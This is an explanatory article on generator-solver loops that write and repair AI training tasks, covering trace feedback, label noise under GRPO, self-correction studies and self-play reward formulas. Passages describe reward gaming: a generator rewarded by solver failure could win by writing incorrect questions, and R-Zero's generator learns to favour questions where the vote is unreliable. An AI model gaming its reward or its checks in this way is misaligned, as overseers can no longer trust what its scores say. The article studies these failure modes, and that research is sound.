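# Repairing generated training data with feedback from a solver agent: how generator-solver loops work and fail

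## What a generator and a solver do, and what a solver's trace shows

A language-model agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. It runs a search or code, reads the result, chooses the next step, and stops when it has a final answer. Developers train agents on large numbers of tasks, and language models now write many of them, often using two models. The *generator*, also called a proposer or challenger, writes a question and a *reference answer* for marking attempts. The *solver* attempts the question without seeing the reference answer. For tasks that do not end in a short answer, such as repairing a program, the generator supplies a checker, usually a script that inspects the outcome. If the solver's results change what the generator writes next, the two models form a *generator-solver loop*.

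### Why models write the tasks

Good training tasks take people a long time to write. To write a multi-hop question, whose answer combines facts from several documents, a person has to search, read and cross-check, and *SAGE* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) calls the cost of collecting such questions from people prohibitive. The large existing collections are also shallow, meaning that their questions take few searches to answer. A model with a search tool needed an average of 1.3 searches per question in Natural Questions, which people annotated, and 2.7 in MuSiQue, which was built partly automatically. According to *TRACE* (2026), an agent that can already make one or two effective searches gains little from more shallow questions.

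Other kinds of agent face the same shortage. *SENTINEL* (2026) describes generated data as the common strategy for teaching tool use, again because human annotation is costly, and *OpenForgeRL* (2026) reports far fewer ready-made tasks for everyday tool use and computer use than for coding. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek left its training algorithms essentially unchanged for one of its models, and its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), credits almost all of the gains from this stage of training to larger, more varied and more easily checked sets of generated tasks and environments.

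### One question through the loop

Suppose a generator working from an encyclopedia is told to write a question that takes four searches. (The ship, school and people here are invented.) It writes, "What is the founding year of the navigation school whose first head once commanded the steamer lost off Cape Arvel?" The reference answer is 1887. The generator plans one search each for the steamer, the *Halden*; its captain, Jonas Reik; the school Reik later ran; and the school's founding year.

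The solver makes four attempts. Each time it searches once, using most of the question as the query, and the top result is the encyclopedia's page on the school. That page gives the founding year and, two lines later, mentions that Reik commanded the *Halden* when it sank off Cape Arvel. All four attempts return 1887.

Two figures summarise the result. *Pass@K* records whether at least one of K attempts matches the reference answer, and here the question passes at K = 4. The *pass rate*, which papers also report as Avg@K, is the share of attempts that match, here 100%. Both figures measure agreement with the reference answer, which may itself be wrong. The generator can learn from them that the question is easy, but not why. For that it needs the *execution trace*, the full record of an attempt with its reasoning, tool calls, returned results and final answer. Here the trace shows that the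 solver made a single query and found, on a single page, two facts that the generator had planned to keep apart.

With the traces in its prompt, the generator rewrites the question. It replaces the shipwreck, which the school's page mentions, with a detail that appears only on the steamer's page: the *Halden* carried the first mail to the island of Sund. It also asks for the birthplace of the school's architect instead of the founding year. The new reference answer is the town of Ostby. The solver now has to find the steamer and its captain, then the school, then the architect, then the birthplace. It answers Ostby in two of its four attempts, and the shorter of the two takes four searches.

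When a question turns out too easy, the facts needed to answer it are often on the same page. Xu and colleagues attribute 35% of the too-easy questions in their generator's first drafts to facts in one document, and another 21% to facts in different documents that one query retrieves together. A generator cannot foresee either problem from its plan alone, because both depend on how the documents are laid out and what the search tool returns. *FORT-Searcher* (2026) describes other shortcuts. A solver can put a name from the question, such as Cape Arvel, straight into a query, or it may answer from memory before it has found any evidence.

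### What a wrong reference answer costs

The finished questions are used to train an agent with reinforcement learning. The agent attempts each question, and a checker compares its final answer with the reference answer. A match earns a reward of 1, and anything else earns 0. The checker does not compare either answer with the facts. Researchers call the reference answer a pseudo-label when nobody outside the loop has checked it.

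The usual training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares several attempts at the same task. An attempt's advantage is the difference between its reward and the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all the attempts pass or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

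A useful task therefore has to produce a mixed group of passes and failures. If each attempt passes with probability p, then n attempts give a mixed group with probability 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ. With eight attempts and a pass rate between 20% and 80%, the probability is at least 83.2%, the figure in *DRIFT* (2026). At a pass rate of 2%, it drops to about 15%. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found that a larger share of problems with no correct attempt correlated with weaker trained models (r = −0.86), although a weaker model will also fail more problems simply because it is weaker.

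The effect of a wrong reference answer depends on whether the agent ever gives that answer itself. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) separates the two cases. If the agent never produces the wrong answer, every attempt scores zero and the computation is wasted. If it sometimes does, training reinforces the error. GRPO gives rare matches extra weight. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) shows that, with yes-or-no rewards, the advantage of a matching attempt is the square root of the ratio of failures to matches. Suppose the generator misread the school's founding year as 1878, and one attempt in eight misread it the same way. That attempt would receive an advantage of about +2.65, and the seven attempts that gave the true year would receive about −0.38 each.

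Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open mathematics model, on problems whose reference answers were all wrong. Its accuracy was 8 to 10% lower than after training on correct answers. The wrong answers were the same model's earlier mistakes, so it reproduced them easily and received an average reward 149% higher than on the correct data, which Zhu and Kang call a confirmation bias loop. Human annotation does not always prevent faulty data. In a sample of 600 database-query tasks, they found and corrected 372 faulty ones, and models trained on the original versions were 5 to 12% less accurate.

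Studies disagree on how many wrong labels training can tolerate. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports good results with random wrong labels on 60% of the problems, and worse results at 90%. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that tolerance varies with the model's earlier training. Qwen models coped with wrong labels in mathematics, but Llama models in mathematics and Qwen models on graph problems deteriorated once half the labels were wrong. Zhu and Kang found no safe level. Performance losses grew from 1.5% when a tenth of the answers were wrong to 9.8% when all of them were.

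The kind of error probably explains part of the disagreement. An agent rarely arrives at a randomly altered number, so such a label mostly wastes attempts. That waste still does harm. When Yang and colleagues tested labels that the model was unlikely ever to output, a small model's average score fell from 44.5 to 36.1 as the share of wrong labels rose from 10% to 50%. A generator's mistake, however, is a plausible answer that another language model may well give too.

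### Four uses of a solver

The simplest way to use a solver is as a filter. In *TRACE*, a separate model call answers the question from the source documents without seeing the proposed answer, and the pipeline discards the item unless the two answers match. The generator gets no feedback from the rejection, and asking it for a new item without any is called *resampling*. This kind of filter measures agreement. Treating agreement as proof of correctness when both models may make the same error is *circular validation*.

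A solver can also measure how difficult a problem is. Rahman and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each problem and kept only problems with between 1 and 15 correct responses, which removes those most likely to give GRPO a group of responses that are all correct or all wrong. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), a report on a model for command-line work, describes a pipeline that estimates difficulty from repeated runs and adds constraints to coding tasks that are too easy. A difficulty estimate applies only to the solver that produced it. A question that a strong solver passes half the time may be too hard for the smaller agent that will train on it. The survey *What Makes Good Agentic Data?* accordingly defines complexity relative to a stated learner and its tools.

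*Trace feedback* uses more of the solver's output by putting its execution traces into the generator's prompt. The generator then revises the item, as in the navigation school example. No model's weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts) change. SAGE repairs search questions this way. DeepSeek's pipeline for coding tasks splits the work among more agents. Several agents attempt each task, and an inspecting agent reads their traces and the task's environment. A repair agent then fixes the faults and adjusts tests that are too easy or too hard before the task goes back for another check.

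In *reward feedback*, the solver's results are turned into a number that is used to update the generator's weights. DeepSeek also does this, using difficulty and correctness as rewards to train its task-writing model. A number carries far less information than a trace and doesn't show which clue to change, but the update affects every task the generator writes afterwards, so the quality of the number matters a great deal. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers on systems that take part in their own improvement, observes that the demonstrated improvement is stronger when the checking signal is more reliable. It ranks formal verifiers as the most reliable signal and a model's assessment of itself as the least.

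### What a failed attempt can mean

Suppose all four attempts at the rewritten question had failed to match Ostby. Any of the following five explanations could account for the score of 0 out of 4, and each calls for a different response.

**The reference answer is wrong.** The traces show attempts in which the solver reaches the architect's page and quotes a different birthplace from it. The generator should correct its answer and keep the question, which is good.

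**The question is ambiguous.** The solver's attempts give different towns as the answer, each with sound evidence, because the school had two buildings by different architects. The question needs another detail. The pipeline in *K2-Horizon* (2026) checks for this fault in advance by listing every entity that satisfies the last step of a question. If there are several, it adds attributes that only the intended answer has.

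**Information is missing.** The solver's queries are sensible but never return the architect's page, perhaps because the search index does not contain it. *K2-Horizon* keeps only questions that can be answered with the search tool the trained agent will use.

**The checker is faulty.** A checker that compares strings rejects an attempt ending with "Ostby, on the north coast", even though the answer is correct. Zhu and Kang found the same fault in mathematics, where software marked correct answers as wrong because they were in a different format.

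**The task is sound and the solver could not do it.** The solver could have found the evidence but stopped early or confused the architect with someone with the same name. The question should stay as it is, at least for a stronger agent.

Some pipelines now sort failures along these lines before acting on them. In *LegoEnv* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an agent reads eight failed attempts to determine whether the checker or environment is defective or the task is merely hard. *IQuest-Q1* makes a similar division during training. It uses the agent's errors as the learning signal, ignores failures caused by the environment in the training step, and excludes a sample from training altogether if the evaluator was at fault.

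Among first-draft items on which the solver's answer did not match, Xu and colleagues attribute 54% to failed retrieval, 20% to other solver errors, 19% to generator errors and 7% to ambiguity. On those figures, roughly three-quarters of the items that a solver-based filter would reject may be sound, and some of them are presumably the hard questions the pipeline was meant to produce. The shares are rough because the model that assigned the causes, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had also acted as generator and solver.

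A trace is also informative when the solver succeeds. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, recommends logging whether the agent searched or answered from memory, whether it used what it retrieved, and whether it changed its query after a failed search. When an answer is wrong, the same log shows whether the agent retrieved poor results or misused good ones.

Reading traces is hard, even for models. *SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,243 failed attempts by search agents, averaging 73 messages and about 65,000 tokens (word fragments), three-quarters of them text returned by tools. An auditing model had to find the step where the attempt went wrong, name the cause and prescribe a repair. The best system did all three in 32.3% of cases. The test was easier than a generator's job in one respect, because the agent's answer was known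 to be wrong, whereas a generator has to consider that the fault may lie in its own reference answer. Even so, resuming the failed runs of one agent, Kimi-K2.6, with the prescribed repairs raised its accuracy on a set of live web-search questions from 34.0% to 45.1%.

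## 2019 to 2024: answer-matching filters and self-refinement

Researchers began using solvers as filters in 2019. Question-answering models at the time answered by copying a phrase from a given passage. They learned to do this from human-written questions, which were always in short supply.

### Round-trip consistency

*Synthetic QA Corpora Generation with Roundtrip Consistency* (Alberti, Andor and colleagues, 2019) turns plain encyclopedia text into training questions with three versions of BERT, a Google language model, trained on human-annotated questions. The first model picks a phrase in a passage as a possible answer, and the second writes a question for it. The third receives the passage and the question, but not the phrase, and produces an answer. The question and answer enter the training set only if this answer matches the phrase. In one example, the passage says that Boston took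 part in the first modern World Series in 1903. The first model picks "1903", the second writes a question about when the Red Sox first went to the World Series, and the third answers 1903, so the pair is kept.

The first two models together act as the generator and the third as the solver. Out of 8 million passages, the filter kept 2.4 million questions from models trained on SQuAD2, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages, and 3.2 million from models trained on Natural Questions. A BERT model then trained on generated questions before training on the human ones from SQuAD2. The share of its SQuAD2 answers that matched exactly rose from 78.7% to 80.1%, and to 81.2% when it trained on both generated sets. These gains combine the effects of the extra data and the filter, but models trained on filtered questions also did better than models trained on unfiltered ones.

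In a small check by hand, 39% of 46 items that the filter kept were correct, against 16% of 44 that it discarded, so most of what it kept was still faulty. If the sample is representative, the filter also discarded between two-fifths and half of all the correct items. Some of the faulty items it kept were presumably cases of *false agreement*, in which the solver's answer matches the reference answer and both are wrong. The faulty items probably did little harm because training ended with the human questions, but no such correction is built in when a reward is computed from a wrong reference answer.

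In later versions the solver became less independent of the generator. *Training Question Answering Models From Synthetic Data* (2020) still used GPT-2 to write the questions and BERT to answer them. *Improved Synthetic Training for Reading Comprehension* (2020) recommended checking the data with a different, preferably stronger, model than the one that would train on it. In *Can LLMs Augment Low-Resource Reading Comprehension Datasets?* (2023), however, GPT-4 wrote the question and the reference answer and then answered its own question. The pipeline treated a match as a sign of quality and a mismatch as a sign that the question was flawed. The 2019 hand check had already undermined the first assumption, and SAGE's figures undermine the second, since the solver was responsible for about three-quarters of the mismatches.

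### Instructions that no solver tested

Chatbots created a demand for a different kind of data, with many kinds of instructions, each paired with an example response to imitate. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, generated this data with GPT-3, which at that point had been trained only to continue text. They wrote 175 tasks by hand to start a pool. At each step, they showed GPT-3 eight tasks from the growing pool, six written by people and two by the model, and GPT-3 wrote new instructions. It then wrote an input and an output for each.

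The filters removed instructions that shared too much wording with existing ones, mentioned images, or were unusually long or short, but no model attempted the tasks a second time to check the answers. The final dataset contained 52,445 instructions with 82,439 worked examples. One of the researchers checked 200 instructions and found that 92% described a valid task, but only 58% of the outputs were correct.

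Training on this data nevertheless raised GPT-3's score on 119 unfamiliar tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, measured by word overlap with human answers. An early InstructGPT model, which OpenAI had trained with human annotations, scored 40.8. Before training, GPT-3 usually produced irrelevant, repetitive text and failed to stop at the right point. An incorrect answer in the right format can still teach a model to respond to the instruction and then stop, but it is much less useful as a reference answer, which needs to be correct.

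*WizardLM* (2023) introduced Evol-Instruct, a method for making instructions harder. ChatGPT rewrote 52,000 existing instructions over four rounds, using one of six operations chosen at random each time. Five of them make an instruction harder by adding a constraint, deepening the question, making the wording more specific, requiring more reasoning steps, or adding a complicated input such as code. The sixth produces a new, rarer instruction in the same field. ChatGPT also wrote the responses, and the resulting dataset had 250,000 examples.

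The pipeline rejected a rewritten instruction if ChatGPT judged that it added nothing, if phrases from the rewriting prompt had leaked into it, or if the response had no content. It also rejected instructions that drew a response of under 80 words containing "sorry". This last rule is the closest the method comes to a solver test. It catches tasks the model gives up on, but a confident wrong response passes and becomes training data. The rewriting prompt specifies a version that is "a bit harder", but no solver checks whether the new instruction is harder.

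This was enough to improve imitation data. In human comparisons on *WizardLM*'s own test set, a small model trained on 70,000 of these examples had a win rate 12.4 percentage points higher than that of Vicuna, a model of the same size trained on 70,000 real user conversations. Rewriting tasks in stages remains common, but pipelines such as *IQuest-Q1*'s now run a solver to measure how hard the rewritten tasks are.

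### Self-Refine: one model writes, criticises and revises

Neither method let the model reconsider what it had written. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, added that step without any training. One model M receives three different prompts in turn. Given a task x, it writes a first draft y₀. It then criticises its current draft and writes a new one with all earlier drafts and criticisms in view:

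fₜ = M(feedback prompt, x, yₜ)

yₜ₊₁ = M(revision prompt, x, y₀, f₀, …, yₜ, fₜ)

The cycle ends after four rounds, or sooner if the feedback lists no further changes. The table shows scores before and after refinement.

| Task | GPT-3.5 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing the sentiment of a review | 8.8 → 30.4 | 11.4 → 43.2 | 3.8 → 36.2 |
| Dialogue responses | 36.4 → 63.6 | 40.1 → 59.9 | 25.4 → 74.6 |
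| Making code faster | 14.8 → 23.0 | 23.9 → 27.5 | 27.3 → 36.0 |
| Making code readable | 37.4 → 51.3 | 27.7 → 63.1 | 27.4 → 56.2 |
| Mathematics | 64.1 → 64.1 | 74.8 → 75.0 | 92.9 → 93.1 |
| Inventing acronyms | 41.6 → 56.4 | 27.2 → 37.2 | 30.4 → 56.0 |
| Using up to 30 given concepts in a text | 28.0 → 37.0 | 44.0 → 67.0 | 15.0 → 45.0 |

Several of the large gains Madaan and colleagues reported, including those for dialogue, sentiment and acronyms, were measured by which text people or GPT-4 preferred. In mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong, scores barely changed. ChatGPT's feedback on its own solutions was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. Scores rose by more than 5 points when an outside source told the model whether its answer was wrong. Madaan and colleagues also examined 35 failures in mathematics and code optimisation and found that the feedback was mostly at fault.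 It put the error in the wrong place in 33% of them and proposed an unsuitable fix in 61%. The model failed to carry out good advice in only 6%.

Later work also reduced some of the other gains. In the concepts task, the first prompt had not clearly asked the model to use every concept. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) added a sentence that did. ChatGPT's first draft then covered 81.8% of the concepts, more than the 67.0% that Self-Refine had reached after revision. Applying Self-Refine to the improved draft lowered coverage to 75.1%. A survey by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, found that Self-Refine's first prompts for mathematics, code and dialogue contained weak or even wrong examples, while its revision prompts gave proper instructions. Part of the measured improvement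 therefore came from poor first prompts.

### Reflexion and CRITIC: criticism from tests and tools

Two other systems from the spring of 2023 based the criticism on something outside the model. In *Reflexion*, by Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), an agent attempts a task and an evaluator scores the attempt. Another model call reads the record of the attempt and the score, then writes a short note on what went wrong. The prompt for the next attempt includes up to three of these notes. This is an early method similar to trace feedback, but the notes go back to the solver, which retries the same task unchanged.

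The evaluator depends on the task. In a text game about household chores, a simple rule triggers a note when the agent keeps repeating an action without effect or takes more than 30 actions. With this rule, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks. For programming, the model writes and runs up to six tests of its own. For multi-hop questions, the evaluator compares the answer with the correct one. Kamoi and colleagues reject this comparison as unrealistic because nobody has the correct answer in real use.

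An experiment on 50 hard Rust programming problems measured the effects of tests and notes separately. GPT-4 solved 60% in a single attempt. With notes but no tests it solved 52%, because it had no check that a program was already correct and went on to break working ones. With tests but no notes it stayed at 60%, and with both it reached 68%. The drop and the gain from the single-attempt score are only four problems each, but the results suggest that an agent needs both a real signal of failure and an explanation of it.

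Tests written by the model can also be wrong. On HumanEval, a set of Python problems, 1.4% of the programs that passed their tests were incorrect, and Reflexion raised accuracy from 80% to 91%. On MBPP, another set, 16.3% of the programs that passed were incorrect, and accuracy fell from 80.1% to 77.1% with Reflexion. Running a test shows what a program outputs, but the model generates the expected output, which can be wrong just as a generated reference answer can.

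*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) uses external tools to check a model's answers. For factual questions, the model answers from memory and then searches Google. It reads up to 400 characters from the top page, uses that text to criticise its answer, and corrects it. It does this for at most three rounds. Gou and colleagues also ran the same prompts without search, so the model had to make up the evidence. The table shows ChatGPT's exact-match scores on 500 questions from each of three collections.

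| Collection | First answer | Revised without search | Revised with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigNQ | 51.8 | 55.2 | 62.0 |
| TriviaQA | 72.9 | 73.5 | 75.1 |
| HotpotQA (multi-hop) | 32.7 | 33.1 | 40.3 |

Most of CRITIC's gain depended on search. Without it, revision helped only a little, and with an older model, text-davinci-003, it did not help on average. The retrieved documents may also have mattered more than the criticism. An agent that searched from the start scored 39.1 on HotpotQA, close to CRITIC's 40.3, and applying CRITIC to that agent's answers lowered the score to 37.9.

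Using a tool made less difference in mathematics, where the model wrote programs and a Python interpreter ran them. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, ChatGPT's score rose from 72.5% to 78.2% with the interpreter's output and to 77.0% without it. An interpreter reports crashes and results, but it cannot show that the model has misread the problem.

Gou and colleagues also made an early comparison of repair with resampling. They used the correct answers to decide which responses to revise, then compared the revisions with the best of several fresh attempts. The revisions scored 4.5 and 3.3 points higher on average for the two models. But the fresh attempts had no access to search, which may explain part of the difference.

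### Revision with and without the correct labels

Huang and colleagues tested how much of the reported success depended on knowing the right answer. A model answered a question, then reviewed its answer and answered again for up to two rounds. In one condition, the researchers used the correct label to stop the process as soon as the answer was right. In the other, the model decided for itself whether to keep its answer. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the last column shows results after two rounds.

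| Model and test | First answer | Revised with labels | Revised without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

The label prevents the model from changing a correct answer, so accuracy in that condition cannot fall, but it doesn't identify what is wrong with an incorrect one. Without the label, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer on GSM8K about three-quarters of the time, and its changes more often made a right answer wrong than a wrong answer right. Accuracy collapsed on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test, partly because the wrong options are often plausible and asking the model to look for problems pushes it towards another option.

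The drop in accuracy varied with the model and the wording of the prompt. After a neutral prompt to verify its answer, GPT-4-Turbo fell only from 91.5% to 91.0% on GSM8K, a difference of one question in a sample of 200. Llama-2, a weaker model, fell from 62.0% to 41.5% with the same prompt. None of the three wordings tested raised either model's accuracy.

A generator-solver loop uses the reference answer in place of the correct label, so it can stop revising at the right time only if the reference answer is correct.

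### When self-correction works, and where reasoning models stand

Kamoi and colleagues reviewed the field up to May 2024 with a stricter standard. They counted a test as fair only if it started from the best answer the model could give with the information available and used no correct labels. By that standard, they found no major study in which a model reliably corrected itself on general tasks through prompting alone. Models revise well when the feedback is reliable, but reliable feedback is hard to produce.

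They identified three situations in which self-correction works. In the first, checking is much easier than answering. For example, a model that lists politicians born in New York can check each name separately. In the second, the feedback comes from a dependable outside source, such as a code interpreter or a search engine. In the third, the model has had special training, often on more than 100,000 examples of feedback. Multi-hop questions partly resemble the list because a model can check them one step at a time, but it still needs a document to check each step properly.

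Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, and they often check and revise along the way, which reopened the question of whether models can correct their own reasoning. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers planted errors in models' reasoning and let the models continue. Every model lost a meaningful amount of accuracy except DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, which was much better at recovering. A planted error may be easier for a model to notice than one it makes itself.

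A separate round of review adds little for reasoning models. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found only marginal gains from applying self-correction methods to DeepSeek-V3, which it classes as a reasoning model, and tentatively suggests that the model already does most of its correcting in the first answer. Both experiments used models that are now well behind the best, and neither shows that a reasoning model can detect the errors that remain after its own checks.

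Studies from 2026 address narrower questions. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) compares tasks, and Chen and colleagues conclude in their survey that unaided revision still has some value when a model can check explicit constraints. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) tests whether further revision helps reasoning models after they have deliberated. Builders of new systems have largely accepted the negative result, and Chen and colleagues report that almost every new refinement system they surveyed takes its criticism from an outside signal such as a program run, a search or a solver. They also cite a study of nine models in which revising literary translations improved fluency and style more consistently than faithfulness to the original. A generator that rereads its own question could likewise make the wording smoother without making the question more accurate.

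### Evidence and opinion in a solver's trace

In the navigation school example, suppose the generator's reference answer is Ostby and the solver gives another town. If the generator is told only that the answers differ, it is in much the same position as GPT-3.5 in the experiment without labels. It has a reason to doubt its answer but no new evidence, so it may replace a correct answer with a wrong one. If the trace includes the architect's page, the generator can check where the architect was born, which is closer to CRITIC with search.

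The solver's final answer is weaker evidence, especially when the same model plays both roles. Comparing several answers from one model can still help somewhat. Huang and colleagues found that a majority vote over nine answers raised accuracy on GSM8K from 76.7% to 88.2%, while a debate between copies of the model, also using nine responses, reached only 83.0%. Voting works when the errors scatter across different answers, but it selects the wrong answer if the model makes the same mistake most of the time.

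SAGE gives its generator the solver's whole trace, but even that is only partly outside evidence. The solver's reasoning is opinion too, and a generator that misread the architect's page the first time may misread it again in the trace.

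## 2025: solver success becomes the reward for writing questions

Self-Refine, Reflexion and CRITIC changed a model's prompt but not its weights. In 2025 several groups began to train the generator itself with rewards. Researchers call this self-play, after programs such as AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by playing against itself. The rules of chess determine who has won, but a generated question comes with no such rules, so each system needs another way to decide whether an answer is right.

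The generator usually begins a training step by writing a batch of questions. The solver attempts each one several times, often eight or ten. A formula converts the pass rate p into the generator's reward, and the solver earns a reward for correct answers. In many of these systems, a single model plays both roles under different prompts. As the solver improves, familiar questions earn the generator less, which pushes it towards harder ones.

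### Two shapes of reward

The simplest generator reward is 1 − p, the share of the solver's attempts that fail. *Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen et al., 2025) uses it to train search agents. On its own, this formula gives the highest reward to questions that nobody can answer. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu et al., 2025) therefore uses 1 − p only when some attempts succeed and others fail, and gives no reward when all of them fail.

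Other systems give the highest reward to questions that the solver gets right half the time (p = ½). *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses 1 − 2|p − ½|, which falls linearly on either side of ½. *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses a bell-shaped curve, exp(−(v − 0.25)² / 0.02), where v = p(1 − p) is the variance of the results and is at most 0.25. The table gives the value of each formula at four pass rates.

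| System | Reward | p = 0 | p = 0.25 | p = 0.5 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search Self-Play | 1 − p | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Absolute Zero | 1 − p, but 0 if all attempts fail | 0 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 |
| R-Zero | 1 minus twice the distance of p from ½ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| SPICE | bell curve in p(1 − p) | 0.04 | 0.82 | 1 | 0.04 |

The argument for a pass rate of one half rests on a result, cited by Huang and colleagues, that puts a lower limit on the distance between the current solver and the best one that training could reach. The limit is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate, so it is highest at one half. A lower limit does not prove that such questions teach the most, and GRPO can use questions with a fairly wide range of pass rates. It needs a mix of right and wrong answers to each question, and eight attempts produce one 90% of the time at a pass rate of 25% and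 99% of the time at 50%. The difference between the formulas matters more at p = 0, where a question may be very hard or broken.

### Answers from running code

In Absolute Zero, the generator writes a short Python program and an input, and Python runs the program to obtain the output. The solver may have to predict the output, find an input that leads to a given output, or write a program that fits a set of examples. Before accepting a task, the system checks that the program runs without errors, uses no packages from a list of risky ones, and gives the same output when run twice.

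The generator does not supply the output, so the reference answer is correct even if the program is pointless. Zhao and colleagues started with one trivial program, which returns its input, and used no human-written problems. The average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a small open model for programming, rose from 40.2 to 50.4 across coding and mathematics tests. That was 1.8 points above the best earlier model of its size, which had trained on 57,000 curated mathematics problems. Most of the gain was in mathematics, where the score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although the model had practised only on code.

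This kind of truth covers only questions that a program can settle. Python cannot look up the year in which a navigation school opened.

### Answers from a majority vote

R-Zero does not use code execution. It starts with two copies of one base model, a generator and a solver, and trains them in turn on mathematics. The solver answers each new question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the pseudo-label. The p in R-Zero's formula is the share of those answers that match the pseudo-label, so it can never be zero. After training the generator, the system draws 8,000 questions from it and keeps those on which between three and seven of the ten answers match the pseudo-label. The solver then trains on these questions and their pseudo-labels.

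Over three rounds, the average mathematics score of Qwen3-4B-Base rose by 6.5 points while the labels became less accurate. Huang and colleagues compared the labels on 200 questions from each round with GPT-4o's answers, and made a separate check with Gemini that ran to a fourth round.

| Round | Correct labels according to GPT-4o | Correct labels according to Gemini | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|
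| 1 | 79% | 71.0% | 48.1 |
| 2 | 69% | 56.2% | 48.4 |
| 3 | 63% | 48.8% | 49.1 |
| 4 | not checked | 42.2% | 46.5 |

The two judges give different levels, and either can be wrong, but both show a steep fall. One reason is that the questions became harder. The first-round solver answered 59% of the first-round questions correctly but only 47% of the third-round questions. The reward probably contributes too. It is highest when the leading answer has only half the votes, so the generator learns to write questions on which the vote is unreliable. Ambiguous questions can split the vote as well as difficult ones.

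Scores rose even though half the labels were wrong by Gemini's count, which is surprising. The choice of model may partly explain this, since Rahman and colleagues found that Qwen models tolerated wrong labels well in mathematics. The two OctoThinker models, which derive from Llama, gained only 2.7 and 2.1 points with R-Zero. Even so, training Qwen3-4B-Base on human-labelled problems gave an average score less than a point higher than training it with R-Zero.

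After its early improvement, the 4-billion-parameter model declined in the fourth round. A 0.6-billion-parameter model peaked after the first round, when 71% of its labels were still correct. Huang and colleagues conclude that wrong labels cannot be the only cause, and suspect that a model trained solely on its own output loses variety or amplifies its biases. Experiments in spring 2026 examined such collapses and the role of the *data gate*, the rule that determines which generated items are allowed into the training set.

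Results were worse when the generator and solver shared one set of weights. Label accuracy fell from 63.4% after the first round to 32.6% after the third, and scores declined from the second round onwards. Huang and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence, because the same model writes the problem and votes on its answer. A follow-up, *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), keeps R-Zero's loop but shows the generator a few human-written examples and mixes human tasks into the training set.

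### Answers from documents

Liu and colleagues say such loops stall because errors in generated questions and answers accumulate, and because a generator that has no information the solver lacks can write few new questions. Their method, SPICE, gives the generator a passage from a collection of 20,000 documents. The generator writes a question and takes the reference answer from the passage. The solver, which is the same model under another prompt, receives only the question and has no search tool.

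Qwen3-4B-Base's average score across mathematics and general reasoning tests rose from 35.8 to 44.9. Liu and colleagues also measured the generator and solver separately. The pass rate of a solver frozen early in training fell from 55% to 35% as the generator trained. When they froze the generator instead, the pass rate rose from 55% to 85% as the solver trained.

A passage is better evidence than a vote, but SPICE relies on the generator to read the passage correctly, and checks only the format of the question and answer. Suppose the generator misreads 1887 as 1878. If the solver never answers 1878, the reward is 0.04 and the generator learns to avoid such questions. If the solver answers 1878 in half its attempts, the reward is the maximum of 1. A mistake that the generator and solver both often make can therefore earn the same reward as a well-judged question.

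Search Self-Play adds a check on the answer. It starts with an answer, such as a person's name, from a prepared list. The generator searches for facts about that answer and writes a question that leads to it. The solver then receives the documents the generator found, mixed with some unrelated ones, and answers without searching. If its answer does not match the original, the system discards the question. The solver then makes its real attempts at the remaining questions, searching for the evidence itself.

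This is the round-trip filter of 2019, applied before the reward. Without it, Lu and colleagues point out, a generator rewarded with 1 − p could win every time by writing incorrect questions. They report better results on all the search benchmarks they tried, both for untrained models and for agents already trained to search. *Dr. Zero* (2026) later trained search agents in a similar loop without curated questions and answers.

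The check shows that the answer follows from the generator's documents, but other documents may support a different answer. If two schools fit the description and the generator found only one, the question still passes. A solver that searches freely and finds the other school is then marked wrong, and under this formula the generator receives the full reward for an ambiguous question.

### Bugs planted in real software

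In December 2025, a team led by researchers at Meta extended self-play to whole software projects. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which starts from real code in a sealed environment. One model first acts as generator. To plant a bug, it works out how to run the project's tests, removes or reverts some code, and then deletes or weakens the tests that would reveal the damage. The solver gets the broken project and the missing tests, but no written description of the bug, and has to make all the tests pass again.

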